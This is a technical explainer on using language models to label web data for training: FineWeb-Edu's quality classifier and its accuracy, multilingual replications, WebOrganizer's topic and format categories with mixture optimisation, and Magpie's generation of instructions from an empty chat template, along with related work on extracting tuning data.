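Here e₁ to e₇₆₈ are the numbers from the embedding model. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, 769 values in total, to bring the result close to Llama's score. Hugging Face trained the classifier on 410,000 of the labelled pages and tested it on the other 50,000. It then rounded the classifier's scores to whole numbers and kept pages with at least a 3, so a page with a raw score of 2.6 was kept.

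The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the held-out pages. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Precision is the share of pages the classifier keeps that Llama would also have kept. Recall is the share of pages Llama would have kept that the classifier also keeps.

The published figure of 82% somewhat overstates how well the classifier finds good pages. *Text Classification*, a copy of the classifier's model card, breaks down the results for 46,867 pages. Llama scored 4,339 of them at 3 or higher, and the classifier kept 2,679 of these, a recall of 62%. It also kept 834 pages that Llama had scored lower, so its precision was 76% and its F1 for good pages was 68%. For the much larger group of pages to reject, F1 was 97%. The published figure is probably the average of the two F1 scores, which is 82.7%.

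More than a third of the pages that Llama would have kept are therefore missing from the selection. Of the 834 pages kept wrongly, 764 were near misses that Llama had scored 2. The classifier also gave the top score of 5 to only three pages, compared with Llama's 125. A regression of this kind tends to pull uncertain cases towards the average, so the classifier is better at separating poor pages from decent ones than at finding the very best.

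All these figures measure agreement with Llama, not with people. If Llama scored every page about gardening one point too high, a classifier that copied the mistake would get a higher F1 than one that corrected it. The labelled pages also came from a single snapshot from early 2024, while the classifier had to score pages going back to 2013.

### What it cost, and what a large model would have cost

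Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or about a month on a server with eight of them. By the estimate given earlier, Llama 3 70B would have needed over 240 times as long just to read the same text. Labelling the sample took much less compute. If each page and its prompt came to 1,500 tokens, reading 460,000 of them would take about 70 GPU-hours, though writing the justifications would add to that. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

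Li, Zeller and colleagues needed to sort FineWeb-Edu by school grade for *LittleLearner* (August 2026), a project to train a model on elementary-school material alone. They estimated that labelling all 6.95 billion samples with Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap commercial model from Google, would cost about $46 million, or $0.0066 per sample.

The estimate depends on the set-up. Li and colleagues combined three sets of prompts, and using only the cheapest, at $0.0014 per sample, would reduce the total to $9.7 million. The number of samples is also surprisingly high. For 1.3 trillion tokens, it implies an average of fewer than 200 tokens per sample, so the samples may be short passages, or they may come from the larger of the two versions of FineWeb-Edu that Hugging Face's *FineWeb* offers. Even the lower total is hundreds of times the cost of Hugging Face's classifier run, which would be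 $18,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

Li and colleagues also used small classifiers, but in stages. They first used a word list to remove texts with too many words that children usually learn after age 12. A very fast classifier sorted what remained, and a model that needed 50 times as much computation then checked about 266 million samples on which the first two steps agreed.

### Higher scores on exam questions

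To test the filter, Hugging Face trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, changing only the data. The model trained on FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the gain there increased the margin over chance by half, from about 8 points to 12.

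A model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed only 38 billion tokens to reach 33.6% on MMLU, while one trained on Matrix, the second-best public dataset on this test, needed about 300 billion. This difference may matter more than the final score to a university group that pays for its own computing.

ARC and MMLU consist of exam questions, though, and the filter selects text that would help someone to teach. Part of the gain could therefore come from more pages on examined subjects rather than better pages on every subject. The filter may also keep more pages that reproduce test questions with their answers, which would raise scores because the model had already seen those answers.

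Hugging Face compared several score thresholds in shorter training runs of 28 billion tokens. A threshold of 3 gave the best balance between performance on the knowledge tests and on others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

### Topics and styles that the filter cut

To compare the topics in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face took 50,000 pages from each dataset, grouped them by similarity, and had Llama 3.1 70B name the 100 densest groups. Pages on education and teaching, and on history, culture and politics, made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb. Pages on business, finance and law, film and theatre, travel, and real estate made up a smaller share. A clear explanation of how a mortgage works may therefore be less likely to be included than an equally clear one about the Roman Senate.

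The difference also shows up in what the trained models can predict. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table gives selected results from Penedo and colleagues.

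| Text | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia: mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Wikipedia: sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu fits academic writing much better than the one trained on FineWeb, even though Hugging Face wrote the prompt to keep research abstracts from dominating. It is worse on conversation, entertainment and sport, and much worse on tweets. The FineWeb model's perplexity was already 2.5 times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English, and the ratio rose to 3.0 with FineWeb-Edu. The prompt doesn't mention dialect, but teaching material is mostly in standard English,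 so filtering for it removes most of the text where other varieties appear. Someone who wants a model to read social media posts would do better to mix FineWeb-Edu with less strictly filtered text.

Word associations also differed between the two datasets. In FineWeb, words for religions often appeared alongside dating, as in "christian dating". Dating was less prominent in FineWeb-Edu, where "man" was associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy", as one might expect from pages on history and health.

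### Comparing Llama 3.3 with human raters

Hugging Face treated Llama's scores as the truth when calculating F1, so the F1 score doesn't show whether people would have given the same scores. For *Judging Quality Across Languages* (JQL), Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings to find out which models to trust. The project aimed to extend the method to 35 European languages.

Fifteen people rated 511 English pages from the FineWeb-Edu sample, using Hugging Face's prompt as their guidelines. Each page received three ratings. In a pilot without training, some raters misunderstood the task despite having the written criteria, so the team added a training session. After that, at least two of the three raters gave the same score for 78.5% of the pages. For 14% of the pages, the highest and lowest ratings were more than two points apart, and the team attributed the widest gaps to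 real differences of opinion about what is educational.

Ali and colleagues then machine-translated the pages into the 35 languages and had a dozen models score them, using the English prompt for every language. They compared the models by Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. It is 1 if the model puts the pages in the same order as the people did, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

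The best models from three families were Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The table's ranges for the large models follow from the p-values that Ali and colleagues report for about 511 pages per language. The last column gives the average for small classifiers trained on each model's labels.

| Annotator | Correlation with people, weakest to strongest language | Small classifier's correlation with people |
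|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.65–0.73 | 0.737 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.64–0.72 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66–0.70 | 0.724 |

The three large models differed little. Llama 3.3 was the most consistent across languages, but the other two matched the human ranking about as closely with well under half the parameters. Size did matter among the smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B did much worse than every other model and often failed to return a valid score, while Llama 3.1 8B was good in some languages and noticeably weaker in others. The small classifiers did slightly better than the large models whose scores they were trained on, partly because they give fractional scores, which produce fewer ties.

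These correlations are probably higher than they would be on ordinary web pages. The team picked 100 pages at each of Llama's scores from 0 to 4, plus 11 with a 5, and pages that differ widely are easier to rank. In Hugging Face's validation set, by contrast, Llama gave 57% of pages a 1. The raters were also members of the researchers' lab, mostly with technical backgrounds. The Polish and Greek test pages were machine translations from English, which are likely to be easier for a model than real web pages in those languages, with their own slang, layout and local references.

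Gemma 3 27B tended to score pages one point higher than the human raters did, so it rarely matched their exact scores compared with other models, even though it was among the best at ranking the pages. With a threshold of 3, filtering by Gemma's scores would keep far more text than filtering by Llama's. The threshold that worked for Hugging Face is therefore specific to its annotator and prompt, and a team that changes either has to choose a new one.

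Ali and colleagues avoided the problem by using percentiles. They kept a page only if three classifiers, one for each annotator, all placed it in the top 40%, or the top 30% in a stricter version. They trained models with 2 billion parameters in 13 languages to compare this method with FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual follow-up to FineWeb. FineWeb2 filtered pages with rules such as minimum lengths instead of a trained classifier. The looser version kept 4.8% more text than those rules and raised benchmark results by 4.3% on average. The stricter one kept 15.8% less text and raised them by 6.7%.

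### Why a German project stayed with Llama

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) of Humboldt University in Berlin chose Llama 3.3 70B to label German web pages, although the model was more than a year old by April 2026. They also considered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B. Llama averaged 71.1 on general benchmarks, compared with 58.4 for Gemma and 58.0 for Qwen, and they preferred the distribution of scores it produced.

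These benchmarks are weaker evidence than the human ratings in JQL, because none of them involves scoring a page. They cover German exam questions and maths problems, following instructions, and answering questions across German and English. Much of Llama's lead comes from the last of these, where it scored 50.4 against 20.7 for Gemma and 18.8 for Qwen. Without that benchmark, Llama still leads, averaging 76.3 against 67.8 for Gemma and 67.9 for Qwen. But in JQL, Gemma ranked pages as well as Llama despite its lower marks in general knowledge. Llama 3.3 was a safe choice because it had also done well in JQL, but a smaller model might have worked equally well with less computing.

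The team read samples of FineWeb-Edu and found that many low-scoring pages were bad, but some held useful information that wasn't written for teaching. They therefore had Llama score 500,000 German pages for coherence, information value and, with Hugging Face's prompt, educational quality. They trained three classifiers on these scores and used them to score about 500 million pages. The classifiers' F1 scores for the pages to keep were 90% for coherence, 79% for information value and 72% for educational quality. The last figure is comparable to the 68% for English, not to the published 82%.

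Each filter improved on random selection. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, repeating the smaller datasets as needed, and averaged the scores on six German benchmarks.

| Selection of German pages | Different tokens available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 billion | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 36.5 |
| High information value | 65 billion | 38.0 |
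| High educational quality | 33 billion | 38.6 |
| All three | 28 billion | 39.2 |

Strict filtering is riskier in German than in English because there is less text to begin with. Only 5% of the pages passed all three filters, so training repeated each of them 3.6 times. The repetition did no visible harm. Even after 7.2 passes, a model trained on these pages scored 40.2, compared with 34.8 for one trained on nearly 200 billion tokens of random pages. Here too, the educational filter lowered the score on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage from a story. The model trained on educational pages scored 36.5, and the one trained on pages selected only for coherence scored 38.3.

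A selection by the German company Aleph Alpha averaged 33.1, worse than random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the smaller, weaker models that labelled it. They may be right, but its documents were also much shorter, at about 300 tokens against 1,150 for the pages that passed all three filters. The comparison can't separate the effect of label quality from that of document length.

### Teams that chose other annotators

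Within months of FineWeb-Edu's release, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described a Chinese version in *CCI3.0-HQ*. They used a similar prompt but had Qwen2-72B score 145,000 Chinese pages. People and GPT-4 checked a subset of the labels and agreed with more than 80% of them.

On a Chinese test set, the English classifier found only 2% of the pages that deserved a score of at least 3, although 91% of its picks were correct. The team's own classifier found about 38%, and 86% of its picks were correct. A small model trained on the pages this classifier selected had an average score of 0.350, compared with 0.326 when trained on the unfiltered Chinese collection. A team can thus reuse the prompt for a new language, but the trained classifier may not work there. The JQL classifiers did work on Arabic, Thai and Chinese without further training, because they used a multilingual embedding model.

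In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea tested a range of models on 100 texts. Fifty were Romanian web pages rated by a student, and the other 50 were translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept their scores from Hugging Face's classifier. The researchers compared scores using root mean squared error, where an error of 1 means that a model's scores were typically about one point off.

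Gemma 3 12B had the lowest error, 0.96, with a Romanian prompt. Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 1.00 with an English prompt and 1.48 with a Romanian one. A gap of 0.04 on 100 texts is not meaningful, but a 12B model needs about a sixth of the computing of a 70B, which was reason enough to choose Gemma when the team had a million pages to label.

The original Llama 3 70B, whose labels were used to build FineWeb-Edu, scored Romanian texts with an error of 1.42 when prompted in English, the highest of any model tested that way, and it failed to follow the instructions 21 times. This is surprising because half of the reference scores came from a classifier trained on Llama's own labels. But Meta supported only English in that release, so the result doesn't prove that the model's English labels are bad. A model that scored every page one point too high would also have a large error and still rank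 the pages perfectly.

Before filtering, food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English web text. The Romanian filter raised that share, while the English filter lowered it. The filtered Romanian pages also contained less science and more finance than the filtered English pages. Both teams used the same five-point scale, so the scale alone does not determine which topics a filter keeps.

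NVIDIA trained its own classifiers on Hugging Face's text samples but replaced the labels. According to NVIDIA's *classifiers.fineweb edu*, one classifier used scores from Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral. GitCode's *nemocurator-fineweb-nemotron-4-edu-classifier*, a copy of an NVIDIA model card, describes another that used scores from NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4-340B. NVIDIA wanted to combine several classifiers so that a page's rating would not depend on the quirks of a single annotator. The licence of the original Llama 3 may have been another reason to relabel.

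Combining annotators doesn't always help. Li and colleagues trained their school-grade classifier on labels that Gemini and Llama agreed on, and compared this with training on labels from Gemini alone that were consistent across different prompts. The Gemini-only labels produced a more accurate classifier, which also less often mistook advanced material for elementary-school text. They argue that two models tend to disagree about borderline texts, so keeping only the labels they agree on removes many of the examples a classifier needs to learn where the border is.

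## WebOrganizer: labelling web pages by topic and format

An annotator can also sort pages into categories instead of scoring them. The labels show what a corpus contains, so researchers can change the proportion of each category. They don't determine which pages to keep, because a category such as "travel" is neither good nor bad. Early training datasets combined known sources, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, whose shares were easy to adjust. FineWeb and similar datasets come entirely from Common Crawl and have no such divisions.

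*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that gives every web page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Travel, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Tutorial. A recipe for lentil soup and a diner's complaint about the soup share the topic Food & Dining, but the recipe's format is Tutorial and the complaint's is User Review. Two Llama 3.1 models labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

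### Drawing up the categories

The team started with existing schemes, including the volunteer-built web directory curlie.org and Google's advertising categories. It drafted broad categories, had Llama 3.1 405B Instruct sort sample pages into them, read the results and revised the definitions. Sorting by website would have produced far too many categories, since the corpus includes 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones.

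The team merged rare subjects into broader categories. Mining, farming and manufacturing became Industrial, and mathematics went into Science & Technology. They also adapted the categories to what a model can work out from a page's text and web address, without its layout. Models had trouble distinguishing comment sections from discussion forums, so the team combined the two. The paper doesn't report which of the final categories the models confused most often.

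Because each page gets only one topic and one format, the definitions include rules for borderline cases:

- A report on a fraud trial belongs to Finance & Business, not Crime & Law.
- A lesson about food belongs to Food & Dining, not Education & Jobs.
- A detailed description of a tourist destination belongs to History, which includes geography, and not to Travel.
- A newspaper interview is an Audio Transcript, not a News Article.

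Some of these rules are arbitrary, and anyone who counts "History" pages without reading the definitions will count some guidebooks too.

The prompt also contained five difficult pages, each with an explanation of the right choice. It listed the 24 categories under the letters A to X, in a random order for each page, because models can favour an option for its position in a list. Llama had to give the letter first and then explain it, the reverse of the order in Hugging Face's prompt for educational value. This meant the model couldn't write out its reasoning before choosing, but a label needed only one token, and the probabilities of the 24 letters showed how uncertain the model was.

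### Learning from probabilities

Wettig and colleagues trained their classifiers on these probabilities, a method known as soft distillation. Suppose there are only three topics, and the page describes a cycling holiday in the Alps. The teacher gives 0.6 to Travel, 0.3 to Sports & Fitness and 0.1 to Transportation. An ordinary label would record only "Travel". In soft distillation, the student learns all three numbers, usually by minimising

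−Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the teacher's probability for category k and pₖ is the student's. The student computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step changes a category's raw score in proportion to qₖ − pₖ. With an ordinary label, q is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others.

| Topic | Teacher | Student so far | Change from the teacher's probabilities | Change from the label "Travel" |
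|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Sports & Fitness | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Transportation | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Training on the ordinary label lowers the student's score for Sports & Fitness, although the student already gives that topic less probability than the teacher does. Soft distillation raises the score, so the student learns from a single page that cycling holidays are partly about sport. The distillation loss is currently 1.02 and reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

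This method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which downloaded weights provide in full. With a service that returns only text, a researcher could ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Estimating the 0.3 for Sports & Fitness with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 84 answers, while reading the probabilities directly takes one run of the model. In either case, the 0.6 for Travel describes how often the teacher would give that answer, not the share of people who would choose it.

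### A million cheap labels, then 80,000 expensive ones

By the earlier estimate, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 110,000 GPU-hours just to read the 200-billion-token corpus once. The classifiers have 140 million parameters and need about 1/2,900 as much computation. Each started as the embedding model gte-base-en-v1.5, which can read up to 8,192 tokens of a page. Unlike Hugging Face, Wettig and colleagues trained the embedding model itself.

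The team trained the classifier in two stages, first on labels that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave to a million pages, then on labels that the 405B model gave to 80,000 of the same pages. The 405B model also labelled another 20,000 pages from the million, which the team set aside for validation and testing. The team did this once for topics and once for formats.

The table shows how often the classifiers chose the same category as the 405B model. The "worst" columns give the lowest accuracy in any single category.

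| Classifier | Topics, average | Topics, worst | Formats, average | Formats, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | 93.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 80.5% |
| Without two-stage training | 91.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% | 74.1% |
| Two stages, but no web address | 92.1% | 86.0% | 88.9% | 80.2% |

The average gains of 1.7 and 1.6 points are too large to be explained by the choice of test pages, because each average covers about 8,000 pages. The 6.4-point gain for the worst format is less certain. If that format made up 1% of the pages, its accuracy would be measured on about 80 pages, and the standard error would be more than 4 points.

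Wettig and colleagues left the hardest pages out of these figures, counting only those where the 405B model gave one category a probability of at least 75%. That was 86% of pages for topic and 79% for format. Even if the topic classifier got every excluded page wrong, it would match the 405B model on 80% of all pages, so its true rate is between 80% and roughly 94%. The 405B model isn't perfectly consistent either, repeating its choice on 98% of the confident pages for topic and 97% for format when the team reshuffled the categories and examples.

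Wettig and colleagues did not report how often the 8B and 405B models agreed with each other or with people. They argued that there are many valid ways to divide up the web and that their categories are not a definitive "ground truth". That is a good reason not to look for one correct list of topics, but once the rules assign a fraud trial to Finance & Business, people can check whether Llama puts it there. On the project's website, the team warns visitors that the example pages may be in the wrong category.

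### Dividing a labelling budget

The 405B model uses about 50 times as much computation per page as the 8B model. Labelling a million pages with the 8B model therefore took about as much computation as labelling 20,000 with the 405B model, or a fifth of what the team used for its 100,000 labels from the 405B model. Adding the 8B labels reduced the classifiers' errors by 21% for topics and 16% for formats.

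Rare categories are one likely reason. A category that makes up 1% of pages occurs only 800 times in 80,000 pages but about 10,000 times in a million. The classifier can learn roughly what such pages look like from the 8B model's labels, and then learn from the 405B model's labels which pages belong in the category. Mixing all the labels would probably work less well, because the 8B model's mistakes would outnumber the 405B model's corrections.

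The results support labelling many pages with a weak annotator first and then a smaller set with a strong one, but they give little evidence about the best split between the two. Wettig and colleagues didn't test whether 20,000 more labels from the 405B model would have helped as much as the million from the 8B, and they didn't report results for a classifier trained on the 8B's labels alone. If that classifier had reached 93%, most of the 405B model's labels would have been unnecessary.

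A cheap way to test whether the stronger model is worth its cost is to label a few thousand pages with both models and have people judge the pages where they disagree. If the stronger model is rarely right where the weaker one is wrong, there is little reason to pay for it. Smaller models did about as well as Llama 3.3 70B in JQL, so a larger model may not label better.

Running even a 140M-parameter classifier on trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute. For its *Olmo 3* family of open models (2025), the Allen Institute for AI kept the 24 topics but switched to a fastText classifier, which needs less. It trained the classifier on the Llama labels and about 507,000 more from two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and o4-mini.

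### Changing the proportions

Wettig and colleagues used the labels to look for a better mixture of pages. They adapted a method called RegMix, training 512 small models on random mixtures for each set of categories. Each model had 50 million parameters and was trained on one billion tokens of text. They then fitted a regression model to predict a small model's error on the MMLU and HellaSwag benchmarks from the proportions in its training data. Finally, they searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted error, capping each category at 6.5 times its natural share so that the supply of pages would not run out.

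The best predicted mixtures for the two benchmarks were very different. For MMLU's academic questions, the mixture raised Science & Technology from 4.1% of the corpus to 26.3%. For HellaSwag's everyday scenes, it cut Science & Technology to 2.3% and raised Home & Hobbies from 5.9% to 16.5% and Tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%.

The 576 combinations of topic and format were too many for this kind of search, so the team found a topic mixture and a format mixture separately and multiplied them. In the mixtures for both benchmarks, Science & Technology makes up 25.5% and Tutorial 20.3%, so science tutorials should make up 0.255 × 0.203, or 5.2%, of the training data. Multiplying makes sense only if topic and format are nearly independent, and they mostly were, with the two sets of labels scoring about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully redundant).

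The team then trained models with one billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy on nine benchmarks, seven of which were not used in the search. It combined the mixture with a quality filter by taking the highest-scoring pages in each category until the category had its share. Pages in categories whose share the mixture increased could therefore be included with lower scores. The two filters were the FineWeb-Edu classifier and DCLM-fasttext, which selects text similar to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

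| Selection of pages | Average of nine benchmarks | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.6 | 57.5 |
| Reweighted by automatic clusters | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| Reweighted by topic | 53.7 | 56.2 |
| Reweighted by format | 53.4 | 60.9 |
| Reweighted by topic and format | 54.6 | 60.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, reweighted by topic and format | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 55.1 | 59.0 |
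| DCLM-fasttext filter, reweighted by topic and format | 56.1 | 63.1 |

Reweighting pages by topic and format worked about as well as the FineWeb-Edu filter, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The combination fixed the filter's weakness on HellaSwag, where models trained on filtered pages had done worse than models trained on randomly chosen ones.

The automatic clusters needed no annotator. An algorithm grouped pages with similar embeddings into 24 clusters, and reweighting these improved results by 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for Llama's topics. With only one model trained per selection, that half-point difference could be chance. Llama's labels were more clearly useful for format, since the clusters mostly followed topic, and adding format to topic brought another 0.9 points. The labels also have names, so people can see what a mixture contains.

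The 512 small models took about 360 GPU-hours for each set of categories, about twice the 183 it took to train one of the billion-parameter models. Wettig and colleagues were also unsure whether mixtures found with such small models would suit larger ones. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures of the same 24 topics and comparing the resulting rankings. The rank correlation was above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had one million. This suggests that models with 50 million parameters were big enough, at least for choosing a mixture for a billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues found that the number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of categories. Their recipe would use 75 small models for 24 topics instead of 512.

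### The hidden preferences of quality filters

A quality filter scores pages one at a time, but it also changes the mix of topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues measured the change by counting labels before and after filtering.

| Category | Share of corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
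| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Knowledge Article (format) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Comment Section (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter selects a mix of topics and formats much like the one RegMix predicted for MMLU. To test how much of the filter's gain comes from this mix, the team trained a model on data with the same proportions of topics and formats as the filtered data, but with pages picked at random within each category. This model got 84% of the filter's average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU. For DCLM-fasttext, the same test recovered only 35% of the average gain, so that filter seems to depend more on finding the better pages within a category.

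The 84% is a rough figure. The filter's total gain was 2.6 points, so a chance difference of half a point in one model's average would change the figure by about 19 percentage points. The filter also helps somewhat within categories. With the proportions fixed at the RegMix mixture, the model trained on pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu filter averaged 56.2, compared with 54.6 for the model trained on random pages.

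Copying the filter's proportions worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text less than training on the filtered pages did. On held-out pages from the unfiltered corpus, perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on random pages, 12.9 for the one trained on the copied proportions and 14.7 for the one trained on filtered pages.

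## Magpie: instructions written by Llama 3 from an empty prompt

Turning a base model into an assistant takes many examples of requests with good answers. An existing instruct model can write the answers, but varied requests are harder to get. People write them slowly and have to be paid. Self-Instruct, a common alternative, uses a few sample requests to prompt a model for more, but the results tend to resemble the samples. Xu, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Magpie* (2024) that Llama 3 can write requests without samples or instructions. They gave it only the markers that open a user's turn, and it wrote something a user might plausibly ask. They then sent that request back to the model to get an answer.

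### Stopping the chat template halfway

Llama 3's chat template assembles a single exchange from four pieces.

| Piece | Contents | Who supplies it in an ordinary chat | Who supplies it in Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the user's turn | A marker that starts a header, the word "user", a marker that ends the header | Software | Researcher |
| Request | Free text | Person | Model |
| Switch to the assistant | A marker that ends the turn, then a header with the word "assistant" | Software | Researcher |
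| Answer | Free text | Model | Model |

In an ordinary chat, the model receives the first three pieces and continues with the fourth. In Magpie's first step, it receives only the first piece, so the most likely continuation is a request. The program stops the model when it produces the marker that ends a turn. In the second step, the program adds the switch to the assistant and runs the model again to get the answer. For example, the 70B model wrote a problem about a tank holding 1,000 litres that loses a fifth of its water on the first day, then three tenths, two fifths and three quarters of what remains on the next three days. The second step should produce the answer, 84 litres.

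Write u for the opening of the user's turn, x for the request, a for the switch to the assistant and y for the answer. Magpie produces a particular pair with probability

p(x | u) × p(y | u, x, a)

An ordinary chat uses only the second factor, because a person supplies x.

Magpie needs downloaded weights, or a service that accepts raw text and lets the customer supply the chat template. Most chat services apply the template themselves, so an empty message reaches the model as a user's turn that has already ended, and the model replies to it instead of writing an instruction.

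Every request starts from the same opening, so all the variety comes from random sampling. Xu and colleagues generated the requests at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25. Higher temperatures made the requests more varied and difficult, but slightly less clear. For the answers, the team always took the most probable token, on the theory that it was more likely to come from the model's training data.

### Why an assistant can write the user's part

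It is a little surprising that Llama 3 can write instructions from an empty prompt, because only response tokens count toward the loss in supervised fine-tuning, so this stage never directly trained the model to predict a request. Xu and colleagues suggested that the model had implicitly memorized what requests look like, but left the question open.

One likely reason is that the model uses the same parameters to predict text at every position. A model that learns to answer questions about Python also gets better at recognising them, which can change what it predicts in the user's turn. Pretraining probably helps too, since the data includes many questions from web forums.

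Researchers need the original tuning data to find out whether the requests are new or memorized, but Meta has not published it. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore studied OLMo 2 13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose tuning data is public. They generated a million samples from the opening of the user's turn and used embeddings to match each sample to the closest of the 939,000 SFT examples.

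Many samples were near-copies of training examples. In one, the model generated a question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with the correct answer, 5,184, as option E. The training set contains the same question with the same answer as option E, and only the wrong options differ. The two texts have an embedding similarity of 0.986 out of 1, but a character-by-character comparison gives 0.70, well below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character comparisons miss at least nine tenths of the repeated material.

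They also tested whether the user marker mattered. With it, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.892, compared with 0.857 when the model received only the marker that starts a text. They attribute this to the chat markers first appearing in post-training, which leads the model to associate them with that data. A model trained by reinforcement learning also repeated a training question on polynomial division word for word, even though this method rewards correct answers and doesn't directly train a model to reproduce questions.

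Llama 3 may well behave the same way, but nobody outside Meta can check. Magpie's requests are best treated as a sample from Llama's approximation of the tuning data, probably with some near-copies among many new requests. They can't be used to reconstruct Meta's dataset, because rare kinds of request may never appear in the sample and temperatures above 1 change how often the others do. The answers may also differ from those Meta trained the model on, because they come from the model after preference training.

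The mix of subjects probably differs as well. More than half of the 70B model's requests were for information and few needed reasoning, while reasoning, tool use and code together made up over a third of Meta's final mix for Llama 3.1. The comparison is only suggestive, because Llama 3.1 is a later release and its mix uses different categories.

Such a sample can still be enough to train a good model. Barbero and colleagues cleaned about 930,000 extracted examples with Google's Gemini 2.5, trained OLMo 2 7B on them, and compared it with a copy trained on the original data. The model trained on extracted data scored 60.5% on MMLU, against 61.2% for the copy, and 78.5% on GSM8K, against 73.8%. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored only 50.3%, against 66.2%, perhaps because too few of the extracted examples required that skill.

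### Steering the subject and language

A system prompt is text before the user's first turn that tells the model what kind of assistant it is. In Magpie, it also indicates what kind of user to expect. If it describes an assistant that helps people solve maths problems step by step, the model writes a maths problem. A similar prompt in Japanese produces maths problems in Japanese, and others produce programming or translation requests.

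When Xu and colleagues added a general-purpose system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, Llama 3 wrote easier and somewhat worse requests. They recommend leaving the system prompt out unless it is used to steer the requests towards a particular subject.

To make a longer conversation, the program adds the opening of another user turn after the first answer, and the model writes a follow-up question. The 8B model sometimes stopped writing as the user here. A system prompt that described a conversation with several rounds of questions made this less likely.

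### Three million examples for $360

The team made two main datasets on a server with four A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100.

| | Magpie-Air | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original Llama 3 70B Instruct |
| Examples | 3 million | 1 million |
| Hours to write the requests | 1.55 | 3.5 |
| Hours to write the answers | 50 | 150 |
| Total GPU-hours | 206 | 614 |
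| Cost per 1,000 examples | $0.12 | $1.10 |

At these rates, Magpie-Air cost about $360 and Magpie-Pro about $1,100. Xu and colleagues answered every request before filtering, which let them filter by the quality of the answers as well. Writing the requests took only 2–3% of the time, so it also makes sense to generate far more than needed and discard the poor ones before paying for answers.

### Filters that were mostly Llama models

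Some of the requests were odd. In one, the user says that a restaurant coffee they were waiting to cool was lighter at the surface than further down, and asks whether the assistant has ever seen this. The team labelled the examples in several ways to help people choose among them.

| Label | Annotator |
|---|---|
| Clarity of the request, from "very poor" to "excellent" | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Difficulty, from "very easy" to "very hard" | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
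| Task category, such as maths or creative writing | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Quality of the answer | A reward model based on Llama 3 |
| Safety | Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for harmful text |
| Distance to the most similar request | An embedding model from outside the Llama family |

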